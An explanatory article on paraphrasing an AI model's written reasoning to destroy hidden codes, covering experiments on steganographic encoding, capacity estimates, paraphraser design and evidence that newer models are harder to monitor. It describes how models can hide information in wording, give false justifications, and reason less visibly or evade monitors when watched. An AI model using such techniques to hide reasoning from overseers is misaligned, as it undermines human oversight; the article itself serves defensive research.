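# Paraphrasing an AI model's reasoning as a safeguard: costs, combinations with other safeguards, and when it is worth using

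## How a trusted paraphraser works

Paraphrasing is a safeguard in which one language model rewords another model's written reasoning before that other model uses it. The model doing the task is more capable, and its developers do not fully trust it. They use a model they do trust, usually a weaker one, to do the rewording. This is meant to destroy any information hidden in the choice of words while keeping their ordinary meaning.

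### Reasoning in writing

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers normally train these models to answer a prompt straight away. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, explains that developers train reasoning models to work through a task in writing before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. This written work is called the chain of thought, the model's reasoning, or its trace.

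*Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, gives an example in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 (the largest number that divides both) by repeated division. 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over, 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21, so the answer is 21. Each line after the first needs the remainder from the line before it.

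A good model could probably solve a problem this small without writing out its reasoning, but it could not do the same with a long one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce each token by running a computation up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can look up intermediate results from earlier tokens, but only results from lower in the stack, so nothing from the top can get back to the bottom that way. The only way down is to write a token and then read it in again as input. Any long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues call the text a form of working memory, which is a fair comparison, since most people can halve 90 in their heads but want paper for long division.

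This makes the trace useful to anyone checking on a model, because the model has to write out some of its working for hard tasks. People can understand the trace by default, since models learn language from human text and tend to keep using words as people do. But nothing in the architecture forces a model to use words only in their dictionary sense.

### What wording can carry

Ray (2022) pointed out in a forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, that a writer can express roughly the same meaning in many ways, such as "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack". The writer can also vary punctuation, word order and spelling, and each of these choices can carry information. When a model uses them to carry steps of its reasoning that the ordinary meaning of the text does not show, the result is encoded reasoning.

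Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, built a toy case to show that a model can hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to give political answers that matched a user's views. The only clue to those views was a biography saying that the user was born in a certain year and liked or disliked the president elected when they were a certain age. To tell whether the user was liberal or conservative, the model first had to work out which election the biography referred to. Roger and Greenblatt trained the model to open its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for one election year. A sentence such as "To determine my opinion, I will consider various factors" would not seem suspicious to a human reader. The model trained this way matched the user's views 80% of the time, against 54% for a model trained to answer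 directly. A third version, which opened with one of the same sentences picked at random, did no better than answering directly, so the gain came from the code.

The researchers had to teach the model the code deliberately, and in two of six training runs it did not learn to use the code accurately. The experiment shows that encoded reasoning is possible, but it is not evidence that models in use are doing it.

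### Generator, paraphraser and monitor

A developer might still want protection against the possibility that a model is working against them. AI control is the practice of deploying a model safely despite that possibility. Developers who use it do not have to settle whether the model's goals are good, because the checks around the model should work either way. Those checks usually rely on weaker models that the developers have reason to trust, along with some human review.

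The generator is the capable model that does the task. The paraphraser is a trusted model that rewords the generator's reasoning. Many set-ups also have a monitor, which is a model or person that reads the reasoning and actions and flags anything that looks harmful. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or investigate it.

The paraphraser rewords the model's reasoning without judging it. If the reasoning contains a plainly worded plan to steal data, a good paraphraser returns the same plan in slightly different plain English, and the monitor is responsible for catching it.

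The paraphraser can be trusted largely because it is weak. Roger and Greenblatt want a model too weak to read hidden information and keep it in the new wording. In most of their tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded text from the stronger GPT-4. A copy of the model that wrote the text would be a better writer, but it might also recognise the hidden information and preserve it.

### One pass of the loop

Take the divisor problem again, and suppose the developer has the paraphraser step in after every line of working. Each such stretch is a segment. The generator writes its first line and stops. Software around the two models sends that line to the paraphraser, with an instruction to keep the meaning and change the wording. When the new line comes back, the software removes the original from the generator's context (all the text the model has to go on as it writes) and puts the new line in its place.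 The generator then carries on from there. Over the whole problem the exchange might go like this:

| Segment | What the generator writes | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, which leaves 147. | Dividing 1071 by 462 gives 2, remainder 147. |
| 2 | Next, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, which leaves 21. | 147 goes into 462 three times, with 21 over. |
| 3 | 147 = 7 × 21 exactly, so the divisor is 21. | 21 fits into 147 seven times and nothing remains, so 21 is the greatest common divisor. |

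When the generator writes segment 2, it takes the number 147 from the paraphraser's sentence, which has replaced its own. By the end, it is answering from a trace worded entirely by the paraphraser.

Suppose the generator chose "leaves" in the first line as a signal, and would have written "remainder" to record something else. The paraphraser wrote "remainder" for no particular reason. When the generator reads the line back, the signal is missing or, worse for the hidden code, wrong. The 147 is preserved because it is part of the meaning. Some hidden information can still survive paraphrasing, and the number of bits that survive is the text's hidden capacity.

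When the software replaces a segment of reasoning with a paraphrase, it also has to remove the original from the KV cache, where the model stores intermediate results for every token in its context. Later tokens draw on those results, so the original wording would otherwise keep influencing what the generator writes. The software discards the stored results for the original segment and has the generator read the new text from scratch, a computation known as prefill. The developer can still keep the original in a log. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, see some reason to look at it, because a generator may mention something true and revealing that its reasoning did not need, and a paraphraser could drop it.

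Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describe a heavier version of the loop, which rewords the whole trace after every step or every few steps. They insist on this frequency because, if the paraphraser ran only rarely, a generator could do a long stretch of encoded reasoning and then state the conclusion in plain words. The rewording would destroy the encoded steps after the generator had already used them, and would preserve the conclusion.

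Experiments often paraphrase the reasoning only once. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) had a GPT model reword roughly the first half of a trace, then gave the reworded text to the model under study as the start of its own reasoning. A deployed system would use the same replacement step but would have to repeat it throughout the reasoning.

### Why a summary does not do the same job

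The reworded reasoning that commercial models show their users does not provide this safeguard. Anthropic gives its customers a summary of the thinking text written by a different model, and the model that did the thinking never receives that summary. According to *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, ChatGPT users also see summaries, while the provider keeps the actual chain of thought private. The generator continues to work from its own wording, so it could still use a signal in that wording.

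The same design limits who can run the loop. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns the raw chain of thought. When a conversation continues, the customer's software sends back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's server decrypts to rebuild the original. Anthropic instructs customers to return these encrypted blocks unchanged. A customer therefore cannot insert new wording into the model's own trace. The model's developer can, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

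### Where the idea came from

Almost as soon as the problem was raised, a commenter on Ray's post suggested training a language model to reword the reasoning while keeping the meaning as close as possible. The commenter also pointed to an earlier proposal, *Note Taking Without Hidden Messages*, which called such a model a Synonymizer and used it on the notes an AI agent writes for itself. Someone replied that mitigations were premature and that the phenomenon should first be demonstrated or measured.

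*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined why writing out reasoning makes models more accurate. One possible explanation was that the wording itself carried useful information, in which case rewording the reasoning should remove some of the gain in accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from grade-school science to algebra word problems, and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. A language model then reworded the beginning of each sample, starting with the first sentence alone, then the first two, and so on. It was not given the question, so it had no incentive to improve the reasoning. The original model continued from the reworded beginning, finished the reasoning and gave an answer. The researchers avoided rewording the whole sample because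 the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and the original model would just have repeated it.

Accuracy with reworded reasoning closely matched accuracy with the original on almost all the tasks, however much of the text was reworded. The share of cases in which the model reached the same answer as before mostly rose smoothly as the rewording extended further into the text. If a hidden message had run through the text, breaking it off halfway should have hurt performance, and agreement would have stayed flat or fallen. For the longest samples on two tasks, algebra and logic, agreement was slightly flatter early on, but accuracy held up there too.

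This is decent evidence that the model did not hide information in its wording. It is weaker evidence about other models, because the samples averaged only four sentences and the model predates those trained to reason at length. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a later version of the test, a metric called paraphrasability. The metric was consistently negative for a model that the researchers had built to encode its reasoning, whichever paraphrasing model or method they used.

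Roger and Greenblatt turned the test, which rewords some reasoning and compares two accuracy figures, into a defence. The defender also rewords the reasoning, but then makes the generator work from the new text. They proposed rewording at several points along a long chain of thought, so that little hidden information could pass from any one part to the next.

### What it costs

Paraphrasing has three drawbacks, all of which Roger and Greenblatt foresaw. One is lower task performance, because the generator has to continue from sentences that a weaker model wrote, and paraphrasing introduces small changes of meaning. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the model originally wrote that being waves was "the only similarity" between light and sound. The paraphraser wrote that they are alike in being waves and different in many other ways, which leaves out the "only". Sheffield and colleagues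 mention a related problem, the loss of hedge words. When a "probably" is dropped, a guess becomes a premise for all the reasoning that follows.

The developer also pays for computing, since the paraphraser must read and rewrite every segment and the generator must then read the new version. The generator cannot begin a segment until the paraphraser has finished the previous one. These delays add up along the trace, even when the paraphraser is cheap to run. Sheffield and colleagues expect frequent rewording to make running a model much more expensive, mainly because it makes the stored results unusable. They would keep it for a few uses, such as important security applications or a model that serves as a trusted monitor.

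## What rewording removes and what it leaves

Rewording lowers the text's hidden capacity, which is the number of hidden bits that survive in it. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so three bits can pick out one of eight possibilities. Roger and Greenblatt measured a large drop in this capacity after rewording. They also say that rewording does not make a model's reasoning more faithful, so if the written reasons were not the model's real ones, rewording does not change that.

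### Hiding a message and trying to read it back

The models of 2023 did not seem to encode their reasoning unless taught to, so Roger and Greenblatt planted hidden messages themselves. An encoder, a program that can call language models, receives a question and a random string of bits and writes an answer with the string hidden inside. The paraphraser rewords that answer. A decoder, which is given the encoding scheme but not the string, then tries to recover the string from the new wording.

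The string stands in for a step of encoded reasoning, such as the remainder 147 in the divisor problem. It has to be random, because a decoder that could work out the message from the question would score well even if the rewording had removed the message entirely. The researchers also scored the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing, since a paraphraser that ruined the text would remove the hidden message too.

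They ran this over many questions and counted how often the decoder recovered the whole string exactly. If the string has n bits and the decoder succeeds in a fraction f of cases, the estimated capacity C, in bits per answer, is:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The first term is what the decoder would learn if every message were decoded correctly. The other two terms subtract the noise, which is how unpredictable the decoder's output remains to someone who knows the true message. The output is correct with probability f. When it is wrong, the formula assumes that each of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong strings is equally likely.

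Suppose the message is 4 bits long, which allows 16 different messages, and the decoder gets half of them right. Then log₂(1/0.5) is 1, so the middle term is 0.5. In the last term, 15 divided by 0.5 is 30, log₂ 30 is about 4.91, and half of that is about 2.45. The capacity is 4 − 0.5 − 2.45, or about 1.05 bits.

Although the decoder is right half the time, the capacity is less than 2 bits, half of the 4-bit message, because correct readings can't be distinguished from wrong ones. As it should, the formula gives the full 4 bits if the decoder is always right and zero if it is right one time in 16, the rate expected from guessing.

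Capacity is an average, so a figure of about 2 bits per answer might describe a code that passes a tiny message almost every time, or one that usually fails but occasionally passes a much longer message. For example, a 30-bit message that survives intact in 8% of answers averages about 2 bits per answer. The second kind of code could be worse for a developer worried about a single serious failure.

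The formula also underestimates capacity somewhat, because it treats a message with one wrong bit as completely scrambled. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other ways of estimating capacity, and the results hardly changed.

### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt used 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions. Before rewording, some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After rewording, the capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer. Answers averaged about 750 to 1,300 characters, so they put the capacity at no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly a thousand characters). This figure assumes that the paraphraser sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, and that the developer penalises answers that look abnormal.

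For comparison, they measured the amount of choice in text written by Llama 2, one of their models. An average answer to the general instructions was 1,274 characters long and involved 783 bits of choice, or a little over 600 bits per kilobyte. A code could never use all of this, since the choice includes what to say as well as how to say it, but 3 bits per kilobyte is still only about half a percent of the total.

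Suppose the paraphraser rewords a 40-kilobyte trace, about 7,000 words, once, when the generator has finished reasoning and is about to answer. If the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte holds for a text this long, up to 120 bits could survive. That is 15 characters at 8 bits each, enough for a decent password. The generator would also have had its original wording available throughout its reasoning.

If the paraphraser steps in after every kilobyte instead, about 3 bits survive from each segment. The total over the trace is still 120 bits, and the generator can look back at all the earlier segments, but each segment can pass less on to the next. To pass on the number 147 in code, the generator needs 8 bits, enough to distinguish the numbers from 0 to 255. At 3 bits a segment, this takes three segments, or about 500 words, for a number that it could have stated openly in one short sentence. A long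 hidden calculation would face this limit each time it carried a result from one segment to the next.

The generator still has some room to encode reasoning within a segment, because it can use its original wording until the paraphraser replaces it. But one kilobyte is much less room than 40 kilobytes. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a capacity this low would make encoded reasoning mostly useless.

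### How far to trust the figure

The 3-bit figure comes from tests on 2023 models, mostly GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as its paraphraser. The researchers had either prompted the models to use the codes or programmed the codes themselves, and no model had learnt them through long training.

This could make the figure too high or too low. A human programmer can agree on a code with the decoder in advance, run long computations to apply it and spend hundreds of hours improving it, while a model in the middle of a task may not be able to do any of this. But Roger and Greenblatt suggest that a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning might find codes that rely on irregularities of language no person would think to use.

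They also assumed that the developer freezes the generator before training the paraphraser. Their figure therefore does not cover a generator that has had a chance to adapt to that particular paraphraser.

The capability gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 may also be a poor guide, because in 2026 the best model a developer can trust as a paraphraser might be much less capable than the model it wants to deploy. Roger and Greenblatt warn that rewording might then degrade performance too much. They also tested only general instructions and maths, and expected code and scientific papers to be harder to reword. A deployer should probably treat 3 bits per kilobyte as a rough estimate of how much hidden information can survive rewording, not as a guarantee.

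### What the paraphraser has to keep

A paraphraser is meant to preserve meaning, so any information that the generator conveys through its choice of content rather than its wording can survive, however good the paraphraser is.

A weak paraphraser also has trouble with text it does not fully understand. If it leaves a puzzling phrase alone, it keeps whatever the phrase may be hiding, and if it guesses at a replacement, it may break the reasoning. This matters more as models' reasoning becomes less like ordinary prose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes findings on its reasoning from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release. AISI found that Astra reasoned in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and used more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI could generally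 follow the reasoning, and expected that more context would explain some of the odd phrases. A paraphraser that receives one segment at a time may not have that context.

### False but plausible reasons

A model can also write reasoning that is clear but untrue. Anthropic researchers tested for this in April 2025 by giving two models hints about how to answer test questions, then looking at cases where the hint had changed the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models in another experiment for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often made up a justification and left out the hint.

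Rewording a false justification produces the same false argument in different words. Even if the text had no capacity to carry a hidden message, it could still mislead anyone who reads it.

However, the low rates of mention probably overstate the problem. *Exame* also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were rated as faithful by other measures. A paraphraser cannot correct an explanation that leaves out an influence or one that invents a reason, though the two faults are different.

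Newer models still write reasoning that conceals what influenced their answers. OpenAI tests for this by changing something in a task and asking a monitor whether the change influenced the model. On two sets of tasks, one about health questions and one about destructive actions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them on independent grounds. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on both sets, even when OpenAI compared reasoning traces of the same length.

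A convincing account can also mislead the monitor. In an AISI security simulation reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. When it saw only the record of actions, it missed 19% of the cases in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. When it could also read the full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain why the monitor got worse, and two models from one family may share blind spots. In OpenAI's broader tests, by contrast, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. The simulation therefore doesn't show that reading the reasoning usually hurts, but it is a reason not to assume that readable reasoning is honest.

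Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a more serious claim from Axios, whose unnamed sources said that some unreleased models had produced misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. This is weak evidence compared with the published tests.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Korbak and colleagues argue that a long series of dependent steps must pass through the text, but their argument doesn't establish how long the series has to be. If a model can do the dangerous part of a task without writing anything down, the paraphraser has nothing to reword.

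AISI estimates this limit by asking the model to solve maths competition problems without any written working. It measures a problem's difficulty by the time a strong student would need, and finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. In results OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

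AISI returned to the question on 2 December in a technical report and an accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the newer figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before it. The two sets of estimates differ, but Astra is far ahead of its predecessors in both.

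Part of this growth seems to come from ordinary progress in building models, so it can happen without any developer trying to make its model's reasoning private. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model. Developers already try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, because lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence for the same link and called on all the leading companies to publish their figures.

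Changes in architecture could speed it up. Some newer designs let results return from a model's last layers to its first without passing through the text, which researchers call opaque recurrence. Redwood Research (2026) warned in September that such designs could rapidly make reasoning much harder to monitor, and asked companies to report, with outside verification, how much opaque recurrence their architectures allow. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped Transformer, which sends its results through the same layers more than once. If that is right, the old argument that hard reasoning must appear in the text is already weaker for one of the leading models.

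When models do write out their reasoning, they are also writing less of it. OpenAI measures monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, including some that were empty or nearly empty. The gap was smaller among longer traces. In one test, Astra also wrote substantially less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading.

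Because of this, more of the model's work happens where the paraphraser cannot change it, though rewording is still as effective at destroying a code.

### Models' growing control over their reasoning text

To encode its reasoning, a model would have to control its wording while still doing the task. OpenAI tests a similar ability by pairing questions from standard benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain words that the problem calls for. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. Long traces are harder to control than short ones, so OpenAI compares traces of similar length to avoid overrating models that write briefly.

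In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The rise appeared on all three sets of questions and with all eight kinds of instruction. AISI ran its own version and also found an increase, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra.

In one example, OpenAI asked models about a historical official and told them to think about anything except the question. In their reasoning, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol briefly expressed concern about the instruction and then wrote down a likely answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. A paraphraser would have only slightly changed the description of that scene.

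The example shows why these scores only partly strengthen the case for rewording. Better control over wording would make it easier for a model to encode reasoning, which a paraphraser helps to disrupt. But a model can also use that control to leave things out, and a paraphraser can't restore what the model omitted.

The scores also measure what models can do when instructed. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI limits its finding to tests with explicit instructions and has no figures on how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. AISI also found that models struggle to keep specified content out of their reasoning when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI calls both control and unwritten reasoning imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. The Russian business publication Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers found some tests in which models with more control were no better at avoiding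 a monitor.

Even so, it is fairly clear that reasoning models are becoming harder to monitor. In December 2025 OpenAI described most leading reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". A year later, AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind also rated its Gemini 4 Argon as less monitorable than earlier versions. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes that model as better than GPT-6 Astra at avoiding reasoning monitors in some tests.

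Unwritten reasoning is the threat with the clearest measured growth, and rewording does nothing about it. The evidence on false reasons is more mixed. Rewording does address encoded reasoning. The skills a model would need for that are improving, but OpenAI has not seen Astra use them to encode its reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that it needed written reasoning to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during a software task. A monitor that could read both the reasoning and the actions detected this every time.

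OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and that the risk of evasion may lie mainly in tasks that need little or no written reasoning. On that evidence, rewording Astra's reasoning today is mostly a precaution in case a later model might learn to hide complex reasoning this way.

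## Choosing the paraphraser and where it acts

A developer who wants to paraphrase a model's reasoning has to choose a model to do the paraphrasing, write its instructions and decide at which points to use it. A company that only rents access to the model that does the reasoning has fewer choices, because the main providers of closed models do not let customers change a model's reasoning.

### How strong the paraphraser should be

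The paraphraser has to be too weak to read a code in the generator's text and carry it over, but strong enough to follow the reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt think one model can often meet both requirements, because rewording an answer is usually easier than producing it. They also warn that a weak paraphraser may not understand the text well enough, or may understand it but be unable to write a good alternative.

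A paraphraser often doesn't understand computer code well enough to remove information hidden in it. A program may call two functions one after the other when either order would work, and the generator could use the order to hide one bit. Ten such pairs could hide ten bits, more than enough for the number 147. To remove the bits, the paraphraser would have to swap some of the calls, but telling whether a swap is safe can require deep knowledge of the codebase.

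Writing an alternative is the harder part when the generator has made one large choice from many options. If it illustrates an abstract idea, its choice of example may carry information, and the paraphraser would have to think of a different example and rework everything that depends on it. Roger and Greenblatt's extreme case is an encryption program that needs a large prime number. Many primes would work, and there are enough 300-digit primes for the choice of one to carry nearly 1,000 bits. The paraphraser may recognise that the number could hide information but be unable to produce another suitable prime.

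Invented names are a smaller version of the same problem. In one test, the hidden message was NNOLMH, the name of a town in a short story. The paraphraser rewrote nearly every sentence but kept the name, since a town's name is part of the meaning.

Even a paraphraser that usually catches such messages lets some information through. Suppose a message has n bits, and the paraphraser and the intended reader each spot it with probability q. The message gets through when the reader spots it and the paraphraser does not. If they do so independently, this happens with probability q(1 − q), so the capacity is about nq(1 − q). For a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits per answer. Almost all the codes that Roger and Greenblatt tested carried less than that after paraphrasing.

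Newer models' reasoning is harder to paraphrase because it leaves more out. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can use another's trace. They gave reader models of varying ability the reasoning for competition maths problems, without the final reply, and had them answer with their own reasoning switched off. All the readers could use traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with little loss. GPT-6 Astra's traces were the most compact. Strong readers used them almost without loss, but weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano recovered only part of Astra's accuracy. Weaker readers sometimes gave a wrong answer even though the trace stated the right one.

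In one algebra step, Astra wrote "Subtract first two gives (b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3". Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several lines for the same step and noted that b and c are different, which allows it to divide by b − c. A paraphraser given Astra's line has to work out that "sum3" means a + b + c = 3, and the line does not explain why Astra ruled out b = c.

This is only indirect evidence about rewording, since a paraphraser does not have to solve the problem. Even the weak readers did better with Astra's traces than without them, but the results suggest that a model chosen mainly for its weakness will struggle with the most compact reasoning. The sensible choice is probably the strongest model the developer still trusts, after a trial on the generator's own traces. The trial is needed because general ability is not a good enough guide. GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the maths problems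 about equally well on their own but differed in how much they gained from Astra's reasoning.

It may also help if the generator was not trained with the paraphraser. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, would prefer to add paraphrasing only at deployment. If a developer has used one paraphraser in training, Schulz suggests deploying with a very different one, in the hope that a code that survives the old paraphraser will not survive the new one.

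### What to tell the paraphraser

Roger and Greenblatt compared two instructions for the paraphraser. The plain one is to change the format and phrasing while keeping all the information in the text. With the context-aware one, the paraphraser also sees the question and must keep only what is relevant to answering it.

The difference between a plain and a context-aware paraphraser matters when the encoded message is part of the content. In one test code, the model opened its answer by giving its age, and each age from 0 to 63 stood for a different message. A plain paraphraser should keep the age because it is information, while a context-aware one should drop it because a chatbot's age has no bearing on a maths problem.

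A paraphraser that can see the question might ignore the generator's reasoning and answer the question itself, wasting the stronger model's work. Roger and Greenblatt checked for this on maths questions by comparing context-aware rewording with cruder ways of removing information. In one, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote its own reasoning and the researchers attached GPT-4's final answer. In another, GPT-3.5-Turbo received GPT-4's answer as a hint and wrote new reasoning. Context-aware rewording scored higher than these and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the paraphraser was evidently using what GPT-4 had written. However, the score measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the text to a reference answer, not whether the final answers were correct.

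The paraphraser may still do some of the reasoning itself. In one of the examples, the original text multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20, and the context-aware paraphrase corrected this to 1/208. The question asked for the chance of drawing a king and then a heart from a shuffled deck, which is 1/52, so the answer was still wrong. In a deployed loop, the generator would continue from a number it had never written, and anyone who read only the paraphrase would miss the generator's mistake. A developer can tell the paraphraser to copy numbers exactly and leave errors alone, but anything copied exactly can carry hidden bits.

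Context-aware rewording suits a single question with a clear goal. It is riskier in a long task, because the paraphraser may drop a detail that matters twenty segments later. The paraphraser also drops asides that might be useful to a monitor, which is another reason to keep the original text in a log.

Fixed style rules can help by narrowing the generator's choices before any paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase or understand. The generator would then have to use the standard example of an idea, such as the first one on its Wikipedia page, and take any prime numbers it needs from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could fix the order of function calls where the order doesn't matter. Roger and Greenblatt also had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked, and this ruled out the most blatant codes, such as long acronyms.

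Rules like these let a simple check do some of what the paraphraser cannot. They also take away some freedom, since the standard example isn't always the best one. Another rule might require the generator to write out its steps in full. Luo and colleagues predict that filling in the missing steps of a compact trace would restore most of its usefulness to weaker readers, but they did not test this.

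The developer also has to set the paraphraser's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and at 1 it picks at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Roger and Greenblatt used 1. Without any randomness, a code could survive paraphrasing. For example, if the paraphraser always turned "leaves 147" into "remainder 147" and "147 left" into "147 over", the generator could still recover its original wording from the paraphrase.

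Choosing the paraphrase's wording at random weakens its link to the original wording. A standard form would break the link completely, because if every version came out as "remainder 147", no one could infer the old wording from the new. Standard forms are practical for arithmetic but much harder to devise for open-ended prose. Random sampling works for both, but the same trace comes out differently each time, which makes errors harder to reproduce. A deployer who uses another company's model as the paraphraser may not be able to set the temperature. Anthropic's newer Claude models, for example, reject any value other than the default.

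### Where to step in

The simplest arrangement is to paraphrase the whole trace once the generator has finished reasoning, then have the generator answer from the new text. The paraphraser has the whole trace, so it can use later lines to interpret an odd phrase, and the software interrupts the generator only once. But because the reasoning is already done, paraphrasing protects only the step from the reasoning to the reply. This protection matters more when the reply is long, such as a report or a program, because the generator may keep drawing on the trace as it writes.

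Rewording by segment covers the reasoning itself. Shorter segments are safer, but they give the paraphraser less context, and splitting up the reasoning can reduce accuracy. The software can partly make up for this by showing the paraphraser the task and the segments it has already reworded.

The developer also has to decide where a segment ends. A fixed length is easy to enforce but may stop the generator halfway through an equation. If the software waits for the end of a step, the paraphraser gets a complete thought, but the generator controls the length of each segment. A reasonable compromise is to wait for the end of a step but set a maximum length.

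Some systems divide a job among several agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. In these systems, the paraphraser can reword only the messages passed between agents or between steps of the job. Roger and Greenblatt warn that copies of a model could communicate through hidden codes, and rewording their messages addresses this risk directly. This approach also takes fewer calls to the paraphraser and leaves tool commands, which must be exact, unchanged. However, each agent can still encode its reasoning within a single step.

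Schulz points out that dividing a task among agents makes encoding harder even without rewording. Each agent sees only the text it needs for its part, so a hidden message would have to be in the passage that the intended agent receives. Schulz also warns that this structure might greatly reduce performance. When a single agent reasons at length before acting, rewording by segment is the only one of these placements that limits encoding during that reasoning.

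### Who can change a model's reasoning

As of late November 2026, the leading closed-model providers documented no way for customers to replace a model's reasoning. OpenAI does not return the reasoning as text, but customers who store their own conversations receive the reasoning in encrypted form to send back with the next request. Google's *Thought Signatures* describes a similar system for Gemini 3, in which customers must return the encrypted reasoning unchanged and get an error if they omit it while the model is using a tool.

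Anthropic has the same rule for Claude's encrypted reasoning. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards also won't continue a reply that the customer has started, so customers can't get around the rule that way.

The newest Claude models also restrict changes to the surrounding text. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the server now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of reasoning are the same as when Claude produced it. If they are not, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to let the server drop the affected reasoning. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic introduced it to make it harder for others to train their own models on Claude's reasoning without permission.

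Customers can still reword messages between agents, but only before the receiving model first reads them. Rewording a message that Claude has already reasoned about will trigger the check.

A customer might instead turn off the model's private reasoning and have it reason in its ordinary reply, which the customer can reword before the next request. The most capable models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Fable and Mythos, reject requests to turn reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 5 allows it, and Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 allow it except at their highest effort settings. Even with reasoning off, some Claude models may refuse a request that seems designed to draw out their internal reasoning.

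Customers can sometimes withhold old reasoning from the model even though they cannot reword it. OpenAI has a setting on supported models that keeps reasoning from earlier turns out of the model's context. Anthropic lets customers leave out reasoning from earlier turns when the model is not using tools. Withholding old reasoning removes any coded messages in it, along with the useful content.

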